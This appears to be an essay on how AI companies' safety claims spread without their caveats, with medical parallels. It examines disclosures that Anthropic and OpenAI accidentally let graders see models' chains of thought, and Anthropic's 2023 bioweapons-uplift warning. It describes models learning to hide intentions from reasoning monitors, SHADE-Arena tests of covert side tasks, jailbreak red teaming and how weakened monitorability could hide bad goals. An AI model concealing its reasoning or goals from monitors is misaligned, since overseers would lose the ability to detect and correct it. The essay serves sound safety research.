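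Citations of Porter and Jick's letter rose noticeably after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1995. Leung and colleagues believe these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. Citation counts cannot show how much they contributed, because drug companies were also spreading the same message in other ways. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* identifies 15 articles, including the letter, that companies used to support five claims about opioids. Overlapping groups of co-authors wrote many of them, so the list represents fewer than 15 independent sources.

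A new term can become an accepted premise as easily as a finding can. In 1989 researchers coined "pseudoaddiction" for the idea that some patients who seem addicted are really seeking relief from undertreated pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed the idea by 2014. Only 18 added to the idea or questioned it, using anecdotes or theory, and none of the 224 tested it.

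### Tamiflu

The history of Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by Roche, is the closest parallel to AI safety claims, because Roche held the evidence while governments acted on the company's summary of it. The United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug before the 2009 influenza pandemic. The US health department said it would reduce hospital admissions and save lives, and Australian and European regulators said it would reduce complications.

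Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most and perhaps all of these claims to one 2003 paper, in which Kaiser and colleagues pooled ten trials that Roche had run in the late 1990s. Four of that paper's authors were Roche employees and a fifth was a paid consultant to the company. Scientific journals had published only two of the ten trials in full. The evidence for the rest came from conference papers, abstracts and, for one trial, Roche's own files.

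The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disagreed. It knew of the same trials but concluded that nobody had shown that Tamiflu reduced complications. It made Roche say so on the label and cited the company for claiming otherwise. But the FDA never publicly challenged the other US agencies that made stronger claims, so a reader could find several official bodies in agreement and easily miss the one that dissented.

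Even the Cochrane Collaboration, an organisation known for careful, independent reviews of medical evidence, repeated the company's analysis. In 2008 it reported that Tamiflu prevented complications such as pneumonia. *Complications* (Cohen, 2009) recounts that a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, wrote in July 2009 to point out that this conclusion came from the 2003 paper and not from Cochrane's own analysis. Readers who treated Cochrane as a second source were therefore counting Roche's trials twice.

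When the Cochrane reviewers asked Roche for the data, the company first offered access under a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract secret. The reviewers refused. In December 2009 Roche promised to release full study reports on the ten trials within days. Over the next year and a half it supplied about 3,200 pages, which covered only parts of the reports. Roche said at various times that another group was doing a similar analysis, that it had to protect patients' confidentiality, that some reviewers lacked independence, and that regulators were the proper judges. Doshi and colleagues agreed that confidentiality was a valid concern but could not see how it applied to a trial's protocol. They also found that the European regulator lacked full reports for at least 15 trials, apparently because it had not asked for them.

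The reviewers eventually assembled 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, from both manufacturers and the European regulator. Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, found that Tamiflu shortened the time to first relief of symptoms in adults by 16.8 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It seemed to prevent about one case of pneumonia for every 100 adults treated, but nobody had verified those cases, and the effect was not significant in the five trials that recorded pneumonia in more detail. The drug caused vomiting in about one adult in 22.

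Parts of Roche's case held up. People who took Tamiflu as a precaution were about three percentage points less likely to develop influenza with symptoms. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that the trials had not settled whether the drug reduced complications, which is weaker than concluding that it did not. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, later pooled 15 trials with 6,166 infected patients, including several trials that Roche had not sponsored. They still found no significant reduction in hospital admissions, though fewer than 1% of untreated patients went to hospital, and the data were consistent with anything from a 52% lower risk to a 29% higher one.

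The stockpiles may even have been a reasonable purchase. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points to observational studies in which severely ill patients who took the drug were less likely to die, and recommends keeping supplies for a pandemic. Such studies are weaker than randomised trials because patients who receive a drug may differ from those who do not. Instead of weighing that uncertainty openly, governments presented the benefits as established, using a summary of trials, most of which outside researchers could not read.

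The full reports also gave the reviewers a better idea than the published papers could of how many trials Roche had run, and they described serious adverse events in trials whose papers had mentioned none. System cards leave similar gaps when a developer does not list all the tests it ran.

### A small field with friends inside the companies

AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers have friends or former colleagues at the companies they write about. An employee may know whether a claim is true long before an outsider can test it, so these contacts can be useful. But a listener can't tell how many sources are behind a remark such as "we've heard that they don't do that." Two people may have heard the same thing from one employee, who may only have read an internal summary. To check the remark, the listener may have to expose a friend. Friendship also encourages people to trust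 a company's statements because they trust its staff, but honest staff can be mistaken, as Anthropic's were about chain-of-thought training.

Researchers cite system cards and company blog posts much as they cite scientific papers, often because no other source exists. An entry such as "OpenAI, 2025" in a list of references looks the same whether it leads to published data or to an unsupported assertion. The conference abstracts in Greenberg's study misled readers in a similar way. Citing company documents does little harm if the writer states what kind of evidence they contain. METR did this when it marked OpenAI's assurance about training pressure as unverified. Someone who later wrote that "METR found no training pressure" would be presenting OpenAI's assurance as an auditor's finding.

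Speed adds to the problem. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages, and newsletter readers want to know within days what it means. A writer compressing that much text will be tempted to cut the qualifications first, although newsletters that quote at length, as thezvi's does, preserve more of them. Early summaries also come out before most outsiders could have tested any of the claims. Commentators praised OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought shortly before the company corrected its account of that practice.

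Researchers have practical reasons to repeat a company's claims. Greenberg noted that a scientist who repeats an accepted claim can find it easier to publish and win grants, even if nobody has checked the claim properly. A researcher who studies how to monitor AI models also needs some assumption about how companies train them, and the company's statement may be the only one available. Each researcher who adopts it acts sensibly, but also makes it look more widely accepted to the next. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow the prevailing view instead of their own information, so that information never reaches anyone else.

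### Why corrections travel less far

Greenberg doubted that cascades in medicine reliably collapse once someone exposes the weak evidence behind them, although in theory they should. Work on retracted papers, which journals formally warn readers not to rely on, gives some support to that doubt. *Post retraction citations in context* follows a 2010 *Cell* paper on Alzheimer's disease that its authors retracted in 2014 because of irregularities in the figures. The researchers could read 33 of the 36 citations from 2015 and 2016 in context. Most were positive, and one of the few critics used the paper as an example of how altered images mislead a field. The paper's authors had said in their retraction notice that the errors did not affect their conclusions, which may explain some of the continued approval. Other retracted papers may have fared differently.

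AI companies revise system cards but do not retract them. Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and listed several changes the next day. One removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that the card had attributed to the new one. Another corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of the group's report.

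Anthropic corrected these mistakes quickly and openly, and none of them affected its main conclusions about risk. But only people who open the new version will see the changelog, and someone who saved the card on the first day or read a summary of it would have no reason to look again. For the Eleos findings, the changelog lists the numbers of the corrected sections but doesn't quote the old wording, so a writer who had relied on those findings would need both versions to see what changed.

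Corrections are also less interesting to repeat. Greenberg pointed out that scientists can write many papers about something they have found, but have little to say about something they failed to find. The scientists in that study cited the data critical of the claim in only one of their own later papers. A safety claim has a similar advantage, because a writer can use it in an argument about policy, forecasting or research, whereas a correction mostly gives people a reason to stop using the claim. And if a claim is repeated without its source, people who rely on it won't know that a correction to that source concerns them.

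Repeated claims are sometimes corrected. In 2017, the *New England Journal of Medicine* attached a warning to Porter and Jick's letter, which was then 37 years old. Becker called this step unprecedented in a *BMJ* editorial. Approving citations of the letter had already become much less common by then.

### How often repetition misleads

These medical examples all became famous because something went wrong. Researchers do not usually map the citations of a claim that everyone repeated correctly, so the cases show how errors spread but not what share of repeated claims are wrong. Greenberg thought that many widely repeated beliefs in medicine rest on sound data. Much of what people repeat about AI models probably does too, as Chan's check of company claims suggests. A writer who keeps the company's name and its qualifications can repeat a claim many times without misleading anyone.

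Experts also know that companies have an interest in being believed, and many discount what they say, as the FDA did with Tamiflu. But discounting a company's statement does not correct for counting it several times. Suppose a cautious reader gives the statement a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which should move even odds to 60%. If the reader then treats five repetitions as independent, the odds reach 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. That is higher than the 75% a more trusting reader would reach by counting the statement once.

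Once a company's name is dropped from its claim, an expert no longer knows to discount it. Tracing the claim back to the company may not require special access. Hayashi found the weakness in Cochrane's conclusion by following its reference to the 2003 paper and checking how many of the ten trials had appeared in a journal.

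## The claim that developers do not train on their models' chains of thought

The belief that leading AI companies do not show graders their models' chains of thought comes largely from advice that OpenAI published in March 2025. Over the following year, commentators came to credit OpenAI with following it. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they had accidentally shown graders the reasoning of several of their models.

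The claim matters because reading a model's reasoning works as a safety measure only if no grader has rewarded the model for making that reasoning look good. Outsiders can learn little about what happened in a company's training runs from evidence about its policy. Even with a complete record of the runs, they could not determine whether the reasoning is candid, because a grader's accidental access to it may be too limited to change what the model writes.

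### How advice became a reputation

OpenAI's advice came from an experiment on its most advanced model at the time. The model had to complete partly written programs so that they passed all their tests, while GPT-4o monitored its reasoning, actions and final output. OpenAI found that this monitor was very good at flagging attempts to cheat the tests, and much better than a monitor that saw only the actions and output. OpenAI's staff also noticed two tricks that the model found during training and that worked in nearly every task.

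OpenAI also studied training that rewards the reasoning itself for meeting set criteria. Performance could improve for a while, but some misbehaviour remained, and the model could learn to hide its intentions. OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most capable models.

The experiment is good evidence that chain-of-thought grading is a bad idea, but it does not show how OpenAI trained the models it sold, and the advice against "strong" pressure does not rule out weak pressure. Even so, thezvi's newsletter post *The Most Forbidden Technique* quoted the advice and called the paper "a clear positive update on OpenAI". That was fair praise for publishing an inconvenient result, but it relied on OpenAI's own paper as evidence.

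In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several outside institutes published a joint position paper in favour of monitoring chains of thought. They accepted that a chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer and may drift from ordinary language. They still thought the ability to monitor it was worth preserving, because a monitor can block a suspicious response, replace it with a safer action or send it for closer review. They also warned that training could easily destroy this ability.

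The researchers argued for restraint, drawing on published experiments, including OpenAI's. They did not audit their employers' training runs. But when employees of rival companies jointly warn against a practice, readers can easily conclude that none of those companies engages in it.

The evidence about particular models was thinner. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had OpenAI's assurance, which it marked as unverified. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report revealed a miscommunication within the company about whether Claude Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed during training. So by the end of 2025, outsiders who believed that OpenAI did not grade chains of thought were relying mostly on its advice to others and on an assurance that nobody outside the company had checked.

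### Anthropic's first two corrections

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had tried to avoid any direct influence on the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, but that a technical error had let the reward depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a subject related to misuse.

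The share was tiny, but training late in a run can influence the finished model more. When a grader scores reports on dangerous subjects, the model's reasoning about those subjects could also plausibly affect the score.

Anthropic also disclosed an indirect influence. Its training of some earlier models included features that could in principle have penalised unwanted content in their reasoning. It dropped these features for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it still began Opus 4.6's training with reasoning written by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5.

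The same card reported a result that gave some cause for concern on SHADE-Arena, a test that instructs a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with only 26% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suggested that the inherited reasoning might be partly responsible for the models' failure to mention such tasks reliably. Two months later, it reported another error in the training of Opus 4.6.

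That report came in April 2026, in a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it did not train against chain-of-thought monitoring, with two exceptions. It had deliberately used filters with access to the model's reasoning to select some of the example transcripts for training. A mistake in a number of training tasks had also given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes.

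The mistake affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. It also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not say what share was affected for either model. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thought it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

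Anthropic's case for the safety of Mythos Preview relied little on the model's reasoning being candid. The company had little confidence that any frontier model fully reports its thinking, and did not think reading its reasoning would reliably detect harmful intent. It relied on the weaker claim that a model needs written reasoning for long, difficult tasks, so complicated planning would probably appear there. The error weakened one of several arguments that the risk was low.

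### Praise for OpenAI, on thin evidence

A post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, criticised Anthropic for repeatedly making this kind of error. The writers thanked Anthropic for its openness and accepted that preserving candid reasoning had not been one of its top priorities, but they faulted its processes. They guessed that many teams had built training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. They estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of someone's time, and that setting up a process to catch such errors should have taken a couple of weeks. They argued that companies will need much better processes once models are dangerous enough for a similar mistake to be catastrophic.

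The same post applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. One reason was that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe an intention to misbehave, as published excerpts from o3's reasoning showed. The other was that the writers had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to avoid training on the models' reasoning.

The excerpts were evidence about o3, since a model that had learned to make its reasoning look good would be less likely to write such things. They could not show how OpenAI had trained its later models. The writers had heard evidence that OpenAI was trying not to train on chains of thought, but Anthropic's staff had also been trying not to. The word "seemingly" was therefore appropriate, but a reader who remembered only the contrast between the two companies would have remembered a stronger claim than the post made.

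### Did the graders use what they saw?

A commenter on the post thought the 8% figure exaggerated the problem. The commenter argued that the reward in the affected tasks depends only on whether the model completed the job. A grader that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would give the same reward whether or not it saw the model's reasoning, so there would be no training against the reasoning.

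This is correct for a program that checks only the result. But a reply pointed out that a company using an AI model as the grader would naturally ask it to judge a run partly by the company's general rules of conduct. Such a grader would probably mark down a model that wrote that it intended to cheat. Even a grader asked only whether the task was complete might do the same.

Anthropic's account partly supports the reply. It wrote that the code with access to the reasoning included "preference models in some cases". A preference model is an AI model that scores outputs by how much people would like them. Anthropic accepted that the error would have applied some supervision to the reasoning, but it did not say how many of the affected episodes a preference model had scored. If the number was small, the commenter was mostly right, and the 8% figure greatly overstates the pressure on the reasoning.

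A direct way to settle the matter is to score the same runs with and without the reasoning and compare the scores. OpenAI published such a comparison when it found errors of its own.

### OpenAI's disclosure

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly shown chains of thought to graders while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of episodes. OpenAI found the errors by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to detect them automatically.

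GPT-5.4 Thinking came out in March 2026, four months after METR published OpenAI's assurance about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's staff found an error in the newer model's training only after building a tool to look for such errors, though this does not show that the earlier assurance was false.

OpenAI had already published monitorability results for the model in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes 13 tests in which a monitor tries to infer a model's behavior from its reasoning. In the version dated 24 April 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat lower overall than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its scores fell substantially on a memory test and a test for scheming. OpenAI's staff reviewed the failures and concluded that flaws in the tests probably caused much of the decline, so they decided to leave both tests out of future cards until they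 had improved them.

That explanation may well be right. But the card's section on chains of thought does not mention accidental grading, so readers in April could not consider it as another possible cause.

In its disclosure, OpenAI concluded that the errors were unlikely to have done substantial damage. It had two main lines of evidence:

- **Similar scores with and without the reasoning.** Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two of the latter agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly.
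- **Steady monitorability.** The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found no difference in its score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI showed a draft to the staff of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and changed it in response to their most important criticisms. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra worry about releasing the models that news of the errors would otherwise have caused. For example, if the news alone had raised someone's estimate of the risk by ten percentage points, the evidence would lower it by eight.

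### Fifteen episodes in a million

OpenAI's checks could still miss effects that are too small or too specific. Suppose two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ slightly. A comparison with that much background variation could easily miss a grader whose score changes 1% of the time because it has access to the reasoning. Redwood Research would have liked OpenAI to publish the average difference in reward between graders with and without access to the reasoning, relative to the overall variation in rewards.

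The review illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the episodes that the affected grader scored, and that the grader gave a lower reward in those episodes and no others. If that grader scored 1.5% of all episodes, the share with a lower reward is:

0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 episodes in a million.

The review gives this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large. The larger figure does fit another case in the review, in which seeing the reasoning changes the score in 1% of the affected episodes:

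0.015 × 0.01 = 0.00015, or 150 episodes in a million.

Whether a rate of 15 in a million matters depends on the size of the training run. The grader would mark down 15 episodes in a run of one million, which would probably change nothing, but 15,000 in a run of one billion, which might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The model's monitorability score could stay the same throughout, because the tests did not check for such rare remarks.

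OpenAI knows how large the run was but did not publish the figure, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood Research considers the size of the run the most important fact missing from the disclosure. It guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. If the affected episodes were of average length, 15 affected episodes in a million would amount to 150 million tokens, and 150 in a million to 1.5 billion.

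The reviewer thought that the larger share, though small, plausibly amounts to more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of declining monitorability has used. The comparison is ten times less worrying with the smaller share. The argument also assumes that weak pressure over many episodes has the same effect as strong pressure over a few. The reviewer knew of no strong evidence against this assumption but thought that companies' own training teams probably understood the question much better.

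OpenAI ran several experiments in which it deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the model sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for those properties. But rare remarks about dangerous goals might respond to training at a different speed, and Redwood hoped OpenAI would test something closer to them.

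Even in the hypothetical case, a monitor would probably catch the model if it tried to do something damaging, because the model's reasoning about the action itself would be unaffected. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had bad goals. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such evidence, and marked the estimate with a question mark.

Redwood Research also warned against paying too much attention to accidental grading. OpenAI, like Anthropic, sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewarding only a model's answers can also affect its reasoning. Either influence may matter more than accidental grading of 1.5% of episodes. A company could therefore truthfully say that it never grades chains of thought and still have models whose reasoning is not candid.

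### Three ways to treat evidence that nobody published

Some of OpenAI's reassurances had no published support. Its staff told the reviewer, for example, that they thought the hypothetical case unlikely but could not share their reasons. The review describes three ways to treat statements like this:

- **Assume the best.** The reader supposes that the missing facts would probably support the company. OpenAI's conclusion then looks very reasonable.
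- **Ignore it.** The reader draws conclusions only from the evidence that is available, and the staff's opinion counts for nothing. OpenAI's case looks somewhat weaker, because in several places it said that something was fine without showing why. The reviewer's own assessment came closest to this approach.
- **Assume the worst.** The reader supposes that the company chose what to publish in order to persuade. By this standard, the review found OpenAI's case "absolutely not convincing".

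Milgrom's skeptical buyer assumes the worst when a seller withholds information. But readers can reasonably ignore OpenAI's silence about the size of a training run, because that information is valuable to competitors. The average difference in reward that Redwood Research asked for would be much less useful to competitors, so a refusal to publish it would be more suspicious.

OpenAI's conduct during the review also counts against the worst assumption. In the first version of the review, the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI responded by adding answers to all the most important questions. The added answers helped every later reader of the disclosure, including those with no reason to trust OpenAI or Redwood Research.

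### Anthropic's August figures

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revised the company's earlier account after Anthropic found more errors, and it gave estimates for six models. Thezvi's newsletter article *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes these estimates, and the table compares them with the company's earlier statements.

| Model | February 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of episodes | Affected by a second error, no share given | 0.2% |
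| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | Affected, no share given | Not in the list |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | | | 2.7% |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had risen more than twentyfold in six months. The estimate for Mythos Preview had fallen, possibly because the August figures count only exposed episodes that Anthropic used for training. In reviewing OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research wrote that Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had all had their reasoning exposed in 8% of episodes. Anthropic had given that figure only for Mythos Preview, and it turned out to be about 40 times too high for Opus 4.6.

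All of the August figures may be too low. Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the problem, but then found more. According to a news article carried by Webull in August 2026, Anthropic described the 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a lower bound and was introducing controls meant to bring the share below 0.1%. The harm also depends on the size of the run, the stage of training and the type of grader.

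Anthropic had also become more pessimistic about the effects. In April it did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, it believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, as its SHADE-Arena results reflected, although it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in general. Generalising from OpenAI's reassuring results is therefore risky. Even if exposure in 1.5% of OpenAI's episodes did very little damage, exposure in 5.1% of Anthropic's may have done serious damage.

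The damage may also outlast the affected models. thezvi argued that the errors permanently reduce confidence in the reasoning of future Claude models, even if Anthropic has now fixed them all. "Permanently" may be too strong, since Anthropic could stop training new models on earlier models' reasoning or find a way to test for what they inherit. But the concern fits Anthropic's account in April, which traced Mythos Preview's reasoning back through several generations to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. The reliability of this reasoning also matters more now, because Anthropic's system for monitoring how its staff use its models now reads the models' chains of thought as well as their outputs.

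No outsider has checked these percentages against Anthropic's training records. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of another part of the August report, but it is based only on the company's internal version.

Anthropic and OpenAI found the 2026 errors themselves and disclosed them publicly, although the news was embarrassing and outsiders could not have discovered the errors. Their openness is a reason to give some weight to their other statements about training. Developers that have reported no such errors may never have checked their training runs for them.

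## Biological weapons claims whose evidence was withheld as too dangerous to publish

Companies say little about how they train their models mainly because competitors would benefit. They have a better reason to withhold evidence about biological weapons, because it might help someone build one. In July 2023 Anthropic warned the US Senate and the public that AI could soon make biological attacks easier, but it kept the findings behind the warning private. Researchers then cited the warning in a debate about whether companies should let anyone download their most powerful models.

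### What Anthropic claimed in July 2023

The warning came from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to jailbreak its model and assessed its answers. They worked without the monitoring that covered the public product. Anthropic drew four conclusions, with different degrees of confidence:

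- Leading models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas the experts studied, but not in all of them.
- A model without safeguards could speed up someone trying to misuse biology, compared with internet access alone, and could let that person do things that would otherwise be out of reach. Anthropic introduced this with "we think".
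- Both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".
- If developers did nothing, such risks might become real in two to three years rather than five or more. Anthropic introduced this with "we worry".

Anthropic also described, in general terms, changes to training and filters that reduced harmful answers. It did not say how many experts took part, which model they tested, how the model scored on the quantitative tests they had developed, or what it meant by "small". It called the details "highly sensitive".

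The claim about speeding someone up concerns uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group that attempts the same task without the model. Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it wanted to run, so it had probably not run one yet. Its experts may have known from experience what an internet search would turn up, but their estimate of uplift would still be an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

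Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given senators the same message a day earlier. Amodei (2023) stated in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. He said current AI systems could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that systems two to three years later would fill in all of them unless developers added suitable safeguards.

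Amodei offered interested senators a more detailed private briefing, and said Anthropic had already briefed government officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting". But he named none of them, and the only account of their opinion came from Anthropic, so the public had little more than Anthropic's word for the claim.

### How the hedges fell away

The wording became stronger during the hearing, as Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows. In his opening remarks, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the written testimony, said that several witnesses put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Amodei's spoken statement kept the words "incompletely and unreliably" but left out the condition about safeguards. Answering a question later, he spoke of biological risks that "are likely to come in two to three years". This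 is stronger than the written claim, because a risk can be substantial without being likely, as with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) summarised the testimony in one sentence, which gave no date and said that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons.

The claim mattered most in the debate about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Anthropic's warning was about models without safeguards, and users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

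Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least at first. Early in the paper they quoted Anthropic's statement accurately, including the words "likely small today", and then recommended that policymakers assume the next generation of models could pose extreme risks. Some pages later, in a list of possible misuses, they cited it again, writing that red teaming of Claude 2 had "identified significant potential for biosecurity risks". This version omits the hedge and the time frame, and it presents a worry about future models as a finding about Claude 2, although Anthropic's post does not name the model its experts tested.

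### Following the citations back

In *Propaganda or Science* (1a3orn, November 2023), a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong followed every citation about biological risk in this part of the paper. The writer looked for evidence that models give people information they could not easily get elsewhere, and that lack of information, as opposed to lack of materials or laboratory skill, is a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon.

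1a3orn judged Anthropic's statements the best evidence cited in the paper by Seger and colleagues, although nobody outside the company could see the data behind them. Most of the other evidence was weaker than the paper implied. Seger and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could re-engineer known harmful compounds, but the closest passage 1a3orn found in OpenAI's document concerned compounds "publicly available online". Another source was a discussion paper whose author had left open how much better models are than search engines.

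The only experiment in the set asked students without advanced scientific training to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. It had no comparison group using a search engine, so it could not measure whether chatbots helped more than a search engine would have. Several other policy documents cited the same experiment, which is the pattern Greenberg found in medicine.

Anthropic's post and Amodei's testimony support 1a3orn's main point, since both contain conclusions and no data. But 1a3orn's essay omits some of its sources' hedges. It paraphrases Anthropic's forecast as an effect "likely to be large" in two or three years, when Anthropic had worried only that the risk might become real by then. It also describes Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, but they recommended assessing risks before release and withholding only the models found to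 be too dangerous.

Many commenters agreed that nobody had shown current models to be much help to a bioterrorist. They mainly objected that the policy paper was about future models, and one pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues say they do not claim that existing models are too risky. Another argued that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably also help with weapons. One of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of its biological sources. A later experiment also lacked a search-engine group. One of its researchers agreed that such a group would have made the work more rigorous, but still expected future models to increase the danger.

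1a3orn also suspected that the charity Open Philanthropy, which had funded much of this research, had paid for the conclusions it wanted. 1a3orn based this suspicion on a pattern of grants, but a commenter who worked at a funded organisation could not recall the charity ever suggesting a conclusion, and remembered it suggesting a topic only once.

The commenters had a good case for caution. Released model weights can't be recalled, so a government may reasonably act on a forecast before anyone has measured the harm. But it should know it is acting on a forecast, and the phrase "identified significant potential" suggests that someone had already measured the harm.

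### The first controlled studies

Amodei's testimony had pointed to similar concerns from the chief executive of RAND, a US research organisation. RAND then ran its own experiment on the models available in summer 2023, in which teams of researchers played attackers planning a biological attack (RAND, 2024). Some teams, chosen at random, had a model and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Experts scored how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The models had their normal safeguards, so the study did not directly test Anthropic's claim about models without them. RAND published its method and scores but not the plans.

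OpenAI published a similar study in January 2024, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It again gave a randomly chosen half of each group a model, GPT-4, in addition to the internet. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by an average of 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. Outsiders can read the design, the average scores and a partly redacted sample response, but they cannot regrade the answers.

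OpenAI's study also cited Anthropic's claims. After listing several published works that showed models giving out information relevant to biological threats, it added that "statements from Anthropic" indicated similar findings. The word "statements" let readers see that this evidence was different in kind from the published works.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded from the available evidence that public models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond that posed by the internet alone. It noted that researchers had little evidence on how better information would lead to harm, since an attacker must also make and release a biological agent.

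Better evidence may already have existed in private. In December 2023, Rocco Casagrande reported to a Senate forum that Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, had been working with developers of leading models since February, and that this work included controlled experiments (*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, 2023).

### Trials of newer models

In 2025, Anthropic described a small controlled study of its own, in which its latest model gave novices "some amount of uplift" on a planning task, though even the best plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a larger effect, with participants who used the model scoring about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic later explained that in such trials one group used the internet, another used Claude without safeguards,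 and biodefence experts graded the plans. This comparison was missing in 2023. Outsiders still see only the summary and have to trust the grading of plans they cannot read.

A written plan is also far from a working weapon. In a post published by METR, a researcher on a later trial noted that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It remained unclear whether a novice could use such knowledge in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or had at most ten participants.

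*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

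The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%), so the models gave no visible advantage. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further on average, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

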